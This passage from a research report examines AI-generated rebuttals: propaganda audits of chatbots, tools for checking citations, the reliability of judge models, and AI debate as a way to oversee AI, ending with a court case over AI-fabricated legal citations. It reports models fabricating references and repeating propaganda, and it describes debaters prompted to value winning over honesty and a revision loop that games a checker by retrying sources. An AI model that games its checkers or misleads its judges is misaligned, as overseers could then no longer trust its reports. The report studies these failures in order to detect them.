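Sun and colleagues conclude that models generally take in new facts more readily than they revise confident errors. This pattern is clear in Qwen, GPT-4o mini and Llama, but Gemini and Phi-4 showed the reverse. A model's accuracy without evidence poorly predicted how it would respond to evidence. Qwen3 32B had the highest share of correct verdicts without evidence, 88 percent, but misleading evidence cut it to 45 percent.

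Most of these models are small or older, and size seems to help, since Llama 3 70B did far better than the 8B version. The results still suggest that telling models to trust the retrieved documents would be a poor remedy. It would help a model correct its mistakes when the source is good, but it would also lead the model to abandon correct answers when the source is bad.

### How often chatbots cite propaganda

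Those experiments put the misleading evidence directly in the prompt. Audits measure how often state propaganda gets into answers in practice, and their results range from under 10 percent to about 70 percent, largely because their questions differed.

In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe the largest audit, in which they put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 responses. Software generated the questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine. Fewer than 10 percent of answers to the propaganda-based questions aligned with Kremlin narratives, one of the lowest rates among the audits, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions. Models sometimes cited the Pravda network, a group of covert Kremlin-linked websites, but they cited reliable news sources much more often.

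Smaller audits had reported higher rates. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found Russian state-attributed sources in nearly 18 percent of 300 responses. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reports that in August 2025 chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35 percent of the time. A year earlier they had declined to answer 31 percent of questions, but by 2025 they searched the web and answered every question. In the preprint of their study, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), Greene and Shapiro criticize earlier work for using few questions and not explaining how it chose them. Newer models may also handle propaganda better. In a test with NewsGuard, described in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR found that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false state narratives.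 AI summaries in search results did less well but still pushed back more often than not.

The British think tank Demos tested how five AI models handle claims from one source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but the late head of Russia's Wagner paramilitary group founded it, and the EU and US have sanctioned it. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that Demos built prompts from 50 of the foundation's claims and that all five models cited it favorably at least once. About 52 percent of responses rejected the claims in some way, while 16.6 percent endorsed them or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, cited the foundation's alleged investigation to support claims about President Zelensky's cryptocurrency mining and Ukraine's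 power shortages.

Another 30.9 percent of responses discussed the topic without disclosing what the source was. Such a response could pass every check of whether the source supports the claim, because the link works and the page contains the statement. The claims were deliberately lurid, and OpenAI replied that the researchers had used a retired model available only to developers, so the percentages don't describe everyday use of current chatbots.

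Rates are highest on subjects that reliable outlets don't cover, known as data voids. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) examined 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about contested or false claims on such subjects. Both models repeated the claim in about 70 percent of answers. When Claude repeated a claim, it flagged or contradicted it 60 percent of the time and presented it as true 28 percent of the time. For Mistral, the figures were 20 and 48 percent.

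One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Russian state-aligned sites reported that it had, and mainstream outlets reported nothing because it hadn't happened. In one answer, Mistral said yes and accurately cited the Russian Ministry of Defense as its source, but added no caveat. Claude also accurately attributed the claim to the ministry, but gave the reader a reason to doubt it by adding that it had found no independent confirmation.

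Blocking bad sites may not be enough. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the sites appeared in the search results for only one of 34 answers, down from 30. Yet about as many answers agreed with the claim as before (10 and 13 of 34), though the sample is too small to rule out a difference.

A rebuttal can create a similar problem on a well-covered subject. If a user tells a model to dispute a true and well-documented statement, most reliable sources will support it, and most sources that contradict it will be unreliable. None of these audits assigned the models a side, so we don't know how often this happens.

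### Advocates and fact-checkers

One defense of selective citation is that advocates are entitled to be partial, just as a defense lawyer isn't expected to make the prosecution's case. In court and in formal debates, where each side is partial by design, an opponent has the motive and the opportunity to bring up the other 80 studies. Nakano and colleagues similarly suggested using debate to train models to look for evidence both for and against a claim.

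A rebuttal in an online argument may never get a reply from a capable opponent. The user who requested it knows that the model was told to disagree, but later readers may not. If they take it for a fact-check, they will wrongly assume that the writer examined the evidence before reaching a verdict and that different evidence would have changed it, when the conclusion was in fact assigned from the start.

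The speed-limit studies are split 80 to 20, so citing five from each group would make the evidence look evenly divided. To be balanced, the fact-checker should report that split and explain why the studies might disagree, but doesn't need to give both sides equal space.

The advocate's defense is therefore reasonable for a text that openly argues one side to readers who will also hear the other, but much weaker for a text that looks like a neutral assessment. Since a model's reply may be posted where readers won't hear the other side, it should state that it argues one side and mention any substantial contrary evidence found in the search. Users who delete those sentences before posting are responsible for the omission.

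## How to check citations against their sources

A reader can check a rebuttal's citations without knowing how the model produced them. A person can follow the procedure below with a web browser, and automated checkers use some version of it.

1. Parse the reference into authors, title, year, venue and identifier or web address, and mark the statement it is meant to support.
2. Confirm that the source exists by looking it up. If nothing matches, search by hand before calling the source fabricated.
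3. Fetch the full text. If you can reach only an abstract or a login page, record the citation as unchecked.
4. Split the statement into atomic claims. Replace pronouns with names and keep every qualifier.
5. Find the passage that bears on each claim, and read the text around it.
6. Decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. If the statement has several citations, judge their passages together.
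7. Keep the statement if its sources support every claim. If they support only a weaker version, revise the statement and return to step 4. Otherwise delete it along with its citation.

Applied to study D in the speed-limit example, the procedure would restore the missing qualifier about speed bumps.

Searching scholarly databases for a cited work can miss works that exist. Zhao and colleagues matched 95.1 percent of their references by title in a first search. They checked the rest by hand and found that the real works among them had usually gone unmatched because software had misread the title or because the work wasn't academic. Rebuttals often cite news stories, government reports and web pages, which scholarly databases mostly don't list.

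### Whether the source exists

Naser looked up each reference in three scholarly databases (CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar) and scored the match from 0 to 100, with these weights:

Matching score = 100 × (0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement)

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both, as a percentage. A score of 80 or more confirmed the reference, and a score from 65 to 79 made it "probable".

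Suppose a model cites "Speed limits and collisions in small towns", but the real paper is "Speed limits and injuries in small towns". The titles share six of their eight distinct words, so their similarity is 0.75. With the right authors and year, the score is 45 + 20 + 20 = 85, which confirms the reference even though the real paper is about injuries. An exact title with the right year but entirely wrong authors also reaches 80. But if a model drops the second half of a real 12-word title, the score is only 30 + 20 + 20 = 70, and the strict rule counts the reference as hallucinated.

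To estimate the rule's errors, Naser drew 75 references from each of three groups: confirmed, probable and rejected. GPT-4.1 mini checked them using web search, so these results include its mistakes. It classified all 75 confirmed references as real, but also 8 of the 75 rejected ones.

Most references that scored below 80 resembled a real publication. About 58 percent of them scored 65 or more, 31 percent scored between 50 and 64, and only 6 percent scored below 30. Naser concludes that models distort real references more often than they invent new ones. That is plausible for the references that scored 65 or more, but an invented title made of common words can also reach 50 because it happens to resemble a real paper.

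Ready-made tools work on similar principles. *CheckIfExist* (2026) introduces one that queries the same three databases and answers within seconds. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested this tool and four others on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
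|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

HalRef was right about as often as flagging references at random would have been, since 32 percent of the references had problems. HalRef is designed for papers in the format of one family of conferences, which may explain this. Badalova and Mayr attribute the tools' errors to misread PDFs, incomplete records and gaps in the databases. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from a single document.

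Tests on tidy data can hide these false alarms. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used one test set of clean database records, some of them deliberately altered, and another of references from actual manuscripts. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the first set but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the second, where only 21 percent of its flags were right. For GPTZero, a commercial checker, 20 percent of flags on the manuscripts were right. The paper's own system searches the web first, and scholarly sites only when the web evidence is inconclusive. It caught 444 of the 467 bad references in the manuscripts with 149 false alarms, so 75 percent of its flags were right.

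A test with no genuine references can't measure false alarms. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a tool on the website AtomGPT flagged 94 of 100 confirmed fabrications from NeurIPS papers, but a program that flagged everything would have scored 100. The more useful finding is that the tool caught fabrications with plausible titles because the listed authors usually matched no real paper with that title. The six it missed happened to resemble a real paper in both title and authors.

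### How much a flag proves

The share of flags that are right also depends on how common invented citations are. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 citations are invented, and that a checker flags 95 percent of those and 5 percent of the real ones. It would flag 19 invented citations and 49 real ones, so about 28 percent of its flags would be right.

- Invented citations caught: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- Real citations flagged: 0.05 × 980 = 49
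- Share of flags that are right: 19 ÷ (19 + 49) = 19/68, or 28 percent

A checker that is 95 percent accurate on both real and invented citations is therefore wrong about most of the citations it flags. It is still useful, because a person has to check only 68 citations instead of 1,000, and only one invented citation remains among the 932 that passed.

The 2 percent rate is close to Zhao and colleagues' estimate for SSRN. They estimated about 0.2 percent for bioRxiv, where only 4 percent of the same checker's flags would be right. But if a model had written the references from memory and 42 percent were invented, the share Naser couldn't match, 93 percent of the flags would be right. A flag on a chatbot's reference list is therefore much stronger evidence than the same flag on a published paper.

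The tools that Badalova and Mayr tested performed much worse than this imaginary checker. HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms, but it flagged 28 percent of sound references and caught only 55 percent of bad ones. At those rates, it would flag about 11 of the 1,000 citations correctly and about 276 wrongly.

### Keeping the references that models agree on

A user can also filter references without a database, because invented references tend to change from one answer to the next. Naser grouped titles by how many of the ten models had cited them. Of the titles cited by only one model, 16.5 percent matched a real publication. The share rose to 87.4 percent for titles from two models and 95.6 percent for titles from three or more. The last figure includes titles that nearly every model cited, and the share for titles from exactly three models was 91.8 percent.

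Asking one model the same question repeatedly works almost as well. Of the references a model gave in at least two of three runs, 88.9 percent were real, compared with 28.6 percent of those it gave only once.

These percentages may be somewhat too high for references written from memory, because models could choose from lists in some of Naser's prompts and so agree on real papers without recalling them. Agreement between closely related models is also weaker evidence. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano shared 54 percent of their combined titles, while most pairs shared 15 to 25 percent.

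The filter discards real but obscure papers, including the one in six that only one model cited. In a rebuttal, it could remove the only study of the town in question and keep famous papers on road safety in general. Agreement between models also doesn't show that a paper supports the statement that cites it.

### Opening the source and testing support

For web sources, the simplest check is whether the address loads. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) describes a checker that passes a link if the server returns status code 200 (success). Some sites return the same code for a login form or a "page not found" message, so a person or program still has to look at the text.

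In the paper's example, the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms links to a calculus textbook. The textbook covers the right topic but contradicts the claim, because it defines the series as an infinite sum.

Deciding whether a passage supports a claim is a problem of textual entailment. A passage entails a claim if a reader who accepts the passage would conclude that the claim is very probably true. If the passage contradicts the claim or leaves it open, the citation fails. For example, "Collisions fell from 50 to 40" entails "Collisions fell by a fifth", contradicts "Collisions rose" and leaves open "The new limit reduced collisions".

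Asking separately whether a source is relevant adds confusion. Six judge models labeled every citation for relevance and for support. They disagreed on 378 decisions, and 263 of those were about relevance, often because a source was on the right topic but contradicted the claim. A checker that needs only a verdict on support can skip relevance, since any passage that supports a claim is relevant to it.

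### Why to split statements

A single verdict on a long statement can hide one wrong detail. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) joined claims from a Wikipedia-based test into groups of four and labeled a group "supported" only if the evidence backed all four claims, as it did for half of the groups. A panel of three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judged 50.5 percent of the groups correctly, about what guessing would achieve. It rejected almost all the groups and recognized fewer than 4 percent of the supported ones.

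Other judges have the opposite fault and accept long texts too readily. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a checker that combines three models' answers. In a test on news summaries of several sentences, most of them accurate, the checker caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models, reading each summary as a whole, caught 21. The checker corrected 15 of that model's errors on these summaries, eight of them because it read one sentence at a time.

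Splitting can also make a checker too strict. GauntletScore accepted 71 percent of the supported claims from Wikipedia, compared with 88 percent for its component model. In a sample of its errors, it mostly rejected fair paraphrases or failed to confirm claims because a trivial detail was missing. A piece of a sentence can also lose its meaning when cut off from the rest, so the procedure replaces pronouns and keeps qualifiers.

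Small error rates add up over a whole rebuttal. If each of ten statements has a 95 percent chance of being supported, and the chances are independent, the probability that all ten are supported is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So about 40 percent of such rebuttals would contain at least one unsupported statement. If 77 percent of statements were supported, the best rate in Onweller and colleagues' audit, only 7 percent of rebuttals would be free of errors. In practice errors tend to cluster, because one misread source can cause errors in several statements. Clustering leaves more rebuttals with no errors but also more with several.

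### Small checkers and judge models

Software can test entailment with a small model trained for the task or with a general model acting as judge. The best-known small checker is MiniCheck, which Tang, Laban and Durrett introduced in 2024. They trained it on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims, and it matched GPT-4 at a much lower cost.

The usual benchmark is LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets, each with a source text and a human label. Its measure is balanced accuracy:

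Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims kept + share of unsupported claims caught)

A checker that accepts everything scores 50 percent on this test. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports a score of 77.4 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. In November 2026 the best published system, nimble-v4-max, scored 79.5 percent, and GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, scored the same. The margin of error is about one point either way, so the ranking among the leaders means little. Checkers have improved far less on this test than general models have on most others.

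Systems with similar scores can make different errors. Hobbs and Hinson ran GauntletScore and each of its three component models on the same 2,992 claims. Two of the components are cheap "decision models", which return a probability instead of text, and the third is a general-purpose frontier model.

| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
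| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The decision models accepted a third of the unsupported claims, and the frontier model rejected a fifth of the supported ones. If 950 of 1,000 statements were supported, deleting everything the frontier model rejected would remove about 40 unsupported statements and 193 supported ones. The supported share would rise from 95 to 98.7 percent. The benchmark's claims may be harder than those in an ordinary rebuttal, in which case fewer supported statements would be lost. Even so, a rejected statement needs to be checked again before anyone deletes it.

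Cost often determines the choice of judge. Hobbs and Hinson cite a study by Onofri and Di Pietro in which ten small open models together scored about 2.9 points below a frontier judge at a sixty-fourth of the price. A newspaper that checks thousands of statements a day might accept the lower score to save money, but a lawyer with 20 citations has little reason to.

Small checkers also lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. *FISCAL* (2025) tested MiniCheck on three sets of financial claims and found recall between 39 and 58 percent. Extra training on synthetic financial examples raised recall from 58 to 85 percent on a test set like the training data, but only from 39 to 47 percent on the hardest outside set.

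Models don't always keep to the documents they are given, which makes more work for checkers. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard that the company Vectara runs for summaries of supplied documents. In October 2026 it listed hallucination rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent for the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6 percent. A trained checker grades the summaries, so the rates include its mistakes.

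### How reliable judge models are

Judge models usually agree well with people when they compare one claim with one source.

| Study | Material | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| *Verified Misguidance* (2026) | Answers from models with search, on five kinds of judgment | Kappa of 0.79 to 0.88 |
| *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) | Citations in Chinese legal research reports | Kappa of 0.82 |
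| *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) | Clinical claims with quotations | 89 to 91 percent |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) | Claims in search answers, several judges and one annotator | 80 to 90 percent |

Human annotators disagree with each other about as much as they disagree with the judge. In the clinical study, the two kinds of agreement were in the same range, and in the study of search answers, two annotators agreed on 88 percent of the claims they both labeled. Some of the remaining disagreement is about how strict to be. In the search study, GPT-5.2 objected to 12 claims that one annotator accepted, mostly borderline overstatements. The stricter reading is often better for a rebuttal, because citations commonly fail by overstating what the source says.

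*Time to REFLECT*, from May 2026, reaches a much less favorable conclusion. Its tests compared a research agent's original work with copies containing planted errors. The best judges scored the original higher for 45.7 percent of reasoning errors, 54.5 percent of tool-use errors and 47.5 percent of errors in finished reports. For the group of errors that includes claims attributed to sources that don't support them, the best judge succeeded 51.9 percent of the time.

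A tie counts as a failure, so these results aren't worse than guessing. A judge that gives both versions four out of five has missed the error but hasn't scored the bad version higher. The errors were also designed to be small and plausible. The judge had to find them in a long text, whereas in the agreement studies someone had already picked out the claim and its source.

Another reason to split the check is that judges found more errors when they scored one part of a report at a time on explicit criteria. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 38.0 to 55.3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5 to 56.9 percent, though both still missed more than 40 percent of the errors. A verdict on one claim and one passage therefore deserves more trust than a judge's overall score for a rebuttal, which is poor evidence about its citations.

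### Panels of judges

Using several judges should help if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If they all err on the same claims, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time.

Ji's panel was close to the second case. It used three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat as skeptic, advocate and subject expert. Each copy judged the claim alone, then read the others' arguments and judged again, and a fixed rule combined the votes. Across six test sets, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 percentage points above a single judge's to 4.4 points below it, and three of the differences could have been chance. The single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of debate. On the test set where the panel beat the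 single judge by 8.5 points, it was 1.3 points less accurate than a reasoning model.

Debate added little because, according to the panel's internal record, the second round mostly repeated the first, and the advocate and the expert tended to be wrong on the same claims, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.93. Rewriting the prompts didn't solve this. The panel misjudged the same 49 of 120 new claims under every version Ji tried. Its stated confidence was unreliable too, since verdicts given with 90 percent confidence or more were right only about 58 percent of the time.

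Ji suggests using different models or giving each judge different evidence. GauntletScore takes the first approach, with components from three providers. It beat the two decision models by about two points on the full benchmark, but its 0.4-point lead over the frontier model could be due to chance. Mixing models may therefore add little over using the best one alone.

### Matching quotations

If a rebuttal quotes its source, software can check without a judge model whether the source contains the quoted words. The program standardizes spacing, line breaks and quotation marks in both texts, then searches the source for the quoted string.

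Exact matching raises false alarms when a writer shortens a quotation with an ellipsis, translates it or quotes another edition, and when scanning has garbled the source. A program that tolerates small differences would avoid many of these, but it might also accept a quotation that omits the word "not".

A quotation can match its source word for word and still mislead. For example, if a report says "It would be wrong to conclude that lower limits made no difference", a rebuttal could quote only "lower limits made no difference". A quotation can also lose its context, as search snippets do.

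Quotations help a checker find the relevant passage, but someone still has to read it. *Verifiable by Construction*, which studies how well models back clinical claims with word-for-word quotations, still needs a judge to decide whether each quotation supports the claim fully, partly or not at all.

### Revising or deleting

Errors in a reference are the easiest to fix, because an authoritative record exists. Rao and Callison-Burch had software fetch the publisher's record for each reference their models wrote. If the titles were similar enough, the model compared the two entries and corrected its own. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9 to 78.3 percent, and the revision introduced errors into only 0.8 percent of the fields that had been correct.

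Separating the steps made a difference. GPT-5 and Claude introduced errors into 4.8 percent of correct fields when they had to search, fetch the record and write the entry in one process. The method helps little when the original entry describes the wrong paper. It fully repaired 58 percent of entries with one or two wrong fields, but only 2 of the 14 in which at least three fields came from another work.

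Repairing a statement is harder because no database holds the correct wording. The writer has to compose a new sentence, which can contain a new error and so needs the same check as the original. The revision may also weaken the argument. If the corrected sentence no longer answers the claim, the writer should delete it, even though its citation is now faithful.

It is tempting to keep the sentence and look for a better source. That is reasonable when the model has simply cited the wrong document from its search results. But a system that keeps trying sources until one passes will exploit the checker's mistakes. The frontier model in the table above accepted 20.5 percent of unsupported claims. If its errors were independent, the chance that it would accept at least one of five unsuitable sources is:

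1 − 0.795⁵ ≈ 0.68

A safer loop changes the statement to fit the source, limits the number of attempts and deletes the statement if they all fail.

### What the procedure cannot see

Much of the evidence is behind paywalls. Largely for that reason, Rao and Callison-Burch could retrieve bibliographic records for only about half of their medical papers from their main source, and the full text is harder to get than the record. A checker that reads only the abstract may miss a qualifier that appears later in the paper. It should report citations it can't check against the full text as unchecked, because leaving them out of the score would reward writers for citing sources the checker can't open.

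The procedure also compares each statement only with the sources it cites, so it doesn't catch selective citation. A checker with access to the model's search history could catch some of this by looking for contrary passages that the model retrieved but left out. *Time to REFLECT* treats this kind of omission as an error in itself. But the search history doesn't include studies the model never found, and readers of the finished rebuttal usually don't have access to it.

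Finally, a false source can support a false statement, so checking for support does not catch unreliable sources. GauntletScore normally ranks sources by quality too, but its developers switched that feature off for the benchmark, which supplies only one text per claim. Its score of 79.5 percent therefore doesn't show that it can recognize an unreliable source. *LegalCiteTrust* goes beyond support by also checking whether a real and accurately described law applies to the question at hand. To decide that, a judge has to consider the whole dispute, not just one statement and one passage.

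## Whether an opponent catches false evidence in AI debates and court filings

An opponent who wants to win has a reason to search for evidence that a rebuttal left out, such as the speed-limit example's 80 studies that found no effect. The opponent also has a reason to look up a suspicious reference or read the page behind a surprising quotation.

To catch false evidence, an opponent needs access to the sources, time to read them and enough knowledge to recognize a fault. The judge must then tell sound objections from bad ones, because an opponent who wants to win also has a reason to attack good evidence. Failures at the two steps compound. If opponents noticed 80 percent of false citations and judges accepted 70 percent of correct objections, judges would discount only 56 percent of the false citations (0.8 × 0.7).

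### How AI debate works

In an AI debate, two language models argue for opposite answers to a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. The judge only has to decide which side made the better case, even if the judge couldn't answer the question alone. The method relies on the assumption that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

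In an influential early test, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues staged debates on questions about long stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Software marked a debater's quotation as verified if its words matched the story. Human judges picked the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent when they had neither the story nor a debate.

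Marking which quotations matched the story made it pointless to invent one. Like any quotation matching, this didn't stop a debater from quoting a line out of context. Only the other debater, who also had the story, could point that out.

### Debates about COVID-19 claims

Most disputes have no single text that software can check every quotation against. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, gave their debaters web sources instead. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for three rounds over claims such as "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness", highlighting their evidence and giving its web address. The judges were 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. They could question the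 debaters but not open the sources.

The same judges also assessed claims with help from a single GPT-4o "consultant", which argued for an assigned answer that was right half the time. Its argument resembles a sourced rebuttal that nobody answers. Each method produced 448 usable sessions.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a consultant |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
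| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The final gap of 10 points between debates and consultants was statistically significant, but the gap of 4.7 points among skeptical judges was not.

Debate helped mainly by protecting judges who started with the right answer. These judges switched in 51 percent of sessions where a consultant argued for the false answer, while judges who started out wrong switched in 75 percent of sessions where a consultant argued for the true one. People were therefore somewhat better at accepting true arguments than at resisting false ones, which a lone advocate could exploit. Across all sessions, 27 to 41 percent of initially correct judges ended up wrong after hearing a consultant, depending on their initial confidence, compared with 12 to 20 percent after a debate. Debates were not significantly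 better than consultants at correcting judges who started out wrong.

The opposing debater seems to have helped by bringing in contrary evidence. Two models that classified the arguments found this tactic in about two thirds of debates but only about half of consultancies.

Part of the advantage may come from the choice of judges. All 68 worked with consultants first, and Rahman and colleagues then invited only 51 of them to the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The 51 also had more practice by then. Their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher, but thoughtful people may get more out of hearing two sides.

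The results also measure verdicts, not how many misused sources the opponent caught. The debaters had plenty of opportunity to mislead, since their prompt included the line "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty" and their sources deliberately included misinformation that supported the false answers. GPT-4o had also expanded the search snippets to give the debaters more to cite. It was supposed to stay close to the originals, but if it added anything, a debater could quote the expanded snippet exactly and still cite a page that didn't contain those words. The opponent had the same kind of material and no way to notice. Two copies of one model may also share blind spots, as the judges in Ji's panel did.

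### When both sides have the same facts

Even if neither side can invent anything, presentation may still sway the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories. One model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had the whole story and were told not to make up facts. Each gave three speeches: an account of the scene, an argument and a rebuttal.

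The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. They made the speeches longer, added technical jargon, included logical fallacies, or built the case around an early piece of information that later speeches kept returning to. The side they rewrote was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Each of 369 participants read one original or rewritten debate and chose a suspect.

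On average, rewriting moved the judges' choices by 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so the results don't show which of them works. The average probably overstates the general effect of such rewriting, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and changed none in the other.

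The opponent also had no chance to respond, because Liu and colleagues changed one side's speeches and left the other side's as they were in the original debate. Nobody in the debate could point out a fallacy or ask what the jargon meant. The experiment is good evidence that judges are vulnerable to unanswered tricks, but it doesn't measure how well an opponent could counter them.

Few judges noticed the tricks. Only 30 percent identified the rewritten side, and those judges chose it less often than the other participants did (48 percent compared with 63 percent). Judges who wrote that they had focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others who explained their choice. This is only a correlation, but it suggests asking judges to look at the evidence before the argument.

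Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. On average, they did little better than guessing between the two suspects. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two rates to speaking order. But that side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories in which it spoke second may have been harder.

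### Debate as a way to check claims

Debate can also be used to check facts, with a model as the judge. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DebateCV, a system in which two debaters receive the same evidence. One argues that a claim is true, the other that it is false, and a moderator gives the verdict. The debaters ran on GPT-4o mini. The test used 500 real claims that human fact-checkers had labeled as supported, refuted, lacking evidence or subject to conflicting evidence.

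| Method | Model that gives the verdict | Accuracy with the fact-checkers' evidence | Accuracy with evidence from automatic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | GPT-4o | 64.2% | 52.2% |
| Three models voting | GPT-4o | 71.2% | 54.4% |
| Two models cooperating | GPT-4o | 75.2% | 57.0% |
| Debate | GPT-4o | 75.8% | 57.4% |
| One model, trained for the task | Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4% | 70.2% |
| Debate, moderator trained for the task | Llama 3.1 8B | 83.4% | 72.0% |

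Debate did much better than a single untrained model, but its score differed from that of two models working together by only two or three claims in 500. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a second model look at the evidence, whether or not it is an opponent. Training the moderator made a larger difference. With the fact-checkers' evidence, it raised the accuracy of debates judged by Llama from 68.6 to 83.4 percent.

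The trained debate system also beat the trained single model without evidence, by 65.0 to 57.6 percent. That gap is wider than the gaps with evidence, so part of the system's advantage can't come from examining sources.

In one example, an opponent caught an omission. The claim was that New Zealand's abortion law doesn't require medical support for babies born alive after an abortion. The debater defending it cited parliament's rejection of an amendment requiring such support. The opponent quoted the law itself, which already required it, and explained that parliament had rejected the amendment as redundant. A single model and a panel of three had both accepted the claim. The opponent could correct the mistake because both debaters had the decisive text in their evidence.

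Opponents also raised weak objections. One claim was that the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on 26 October 2020. The debater assigned to refute it argued that "confirmed" could mean the day she took up her duties, the 27th. The moderator rejected this, but untrained moderators often gave such objections too much weight. With evidence from automatic search, the untrained Llama moderator wrongly labeled 26.2 percent of claims as having conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, compared with 12.6 percent for the single model. He et al. suggest that the moderator was trying to agree with both sides. Training reduced its figure to 1.5 percent.

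### Two corrections that failed

In court, each side has a lawyer who knows the law, can search nearly complete databases of cases and benefits from discrediting the other side's brief. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which many states have copied, also makes lawyers responsible for what they sign. By signing a brief, a lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the brief.

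*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* was a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery over the advance payment of legal fees. According to the judge, Lori W. Will (2026), the plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026, and five days later the defendants' lawyers reported that it contained invented citations, quotations and statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, filed a corrected version and admitted that he had used an AI tool to revise the text.

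The correction removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. For example, the brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* (2002) for the idea that people who manage a company nearly always have a financial stake aligned with it. The decision is real, but it concerns the use of company funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea. Software could detect the invented quotation, but without the quotation marks, someone has to read the case to find the misattribution.

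The defendants' lawyers read the cases and immediately reported the remaining errors. Rollo replied that the authorities were real and supported his arguments, and complained that the other side should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will answered that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer gives a court false citations. The opponent therefore caught both the inventions and the misdescriptions, but the author's own check had missed the misdescriptions.

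Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. He had drafted and condensed arguments with Perplexity Enterprise, a tool that searches the web, and left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In November the court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. It did not penalize the firm, which had a written policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. The plaintiffs had already won on the question the brief addressed.

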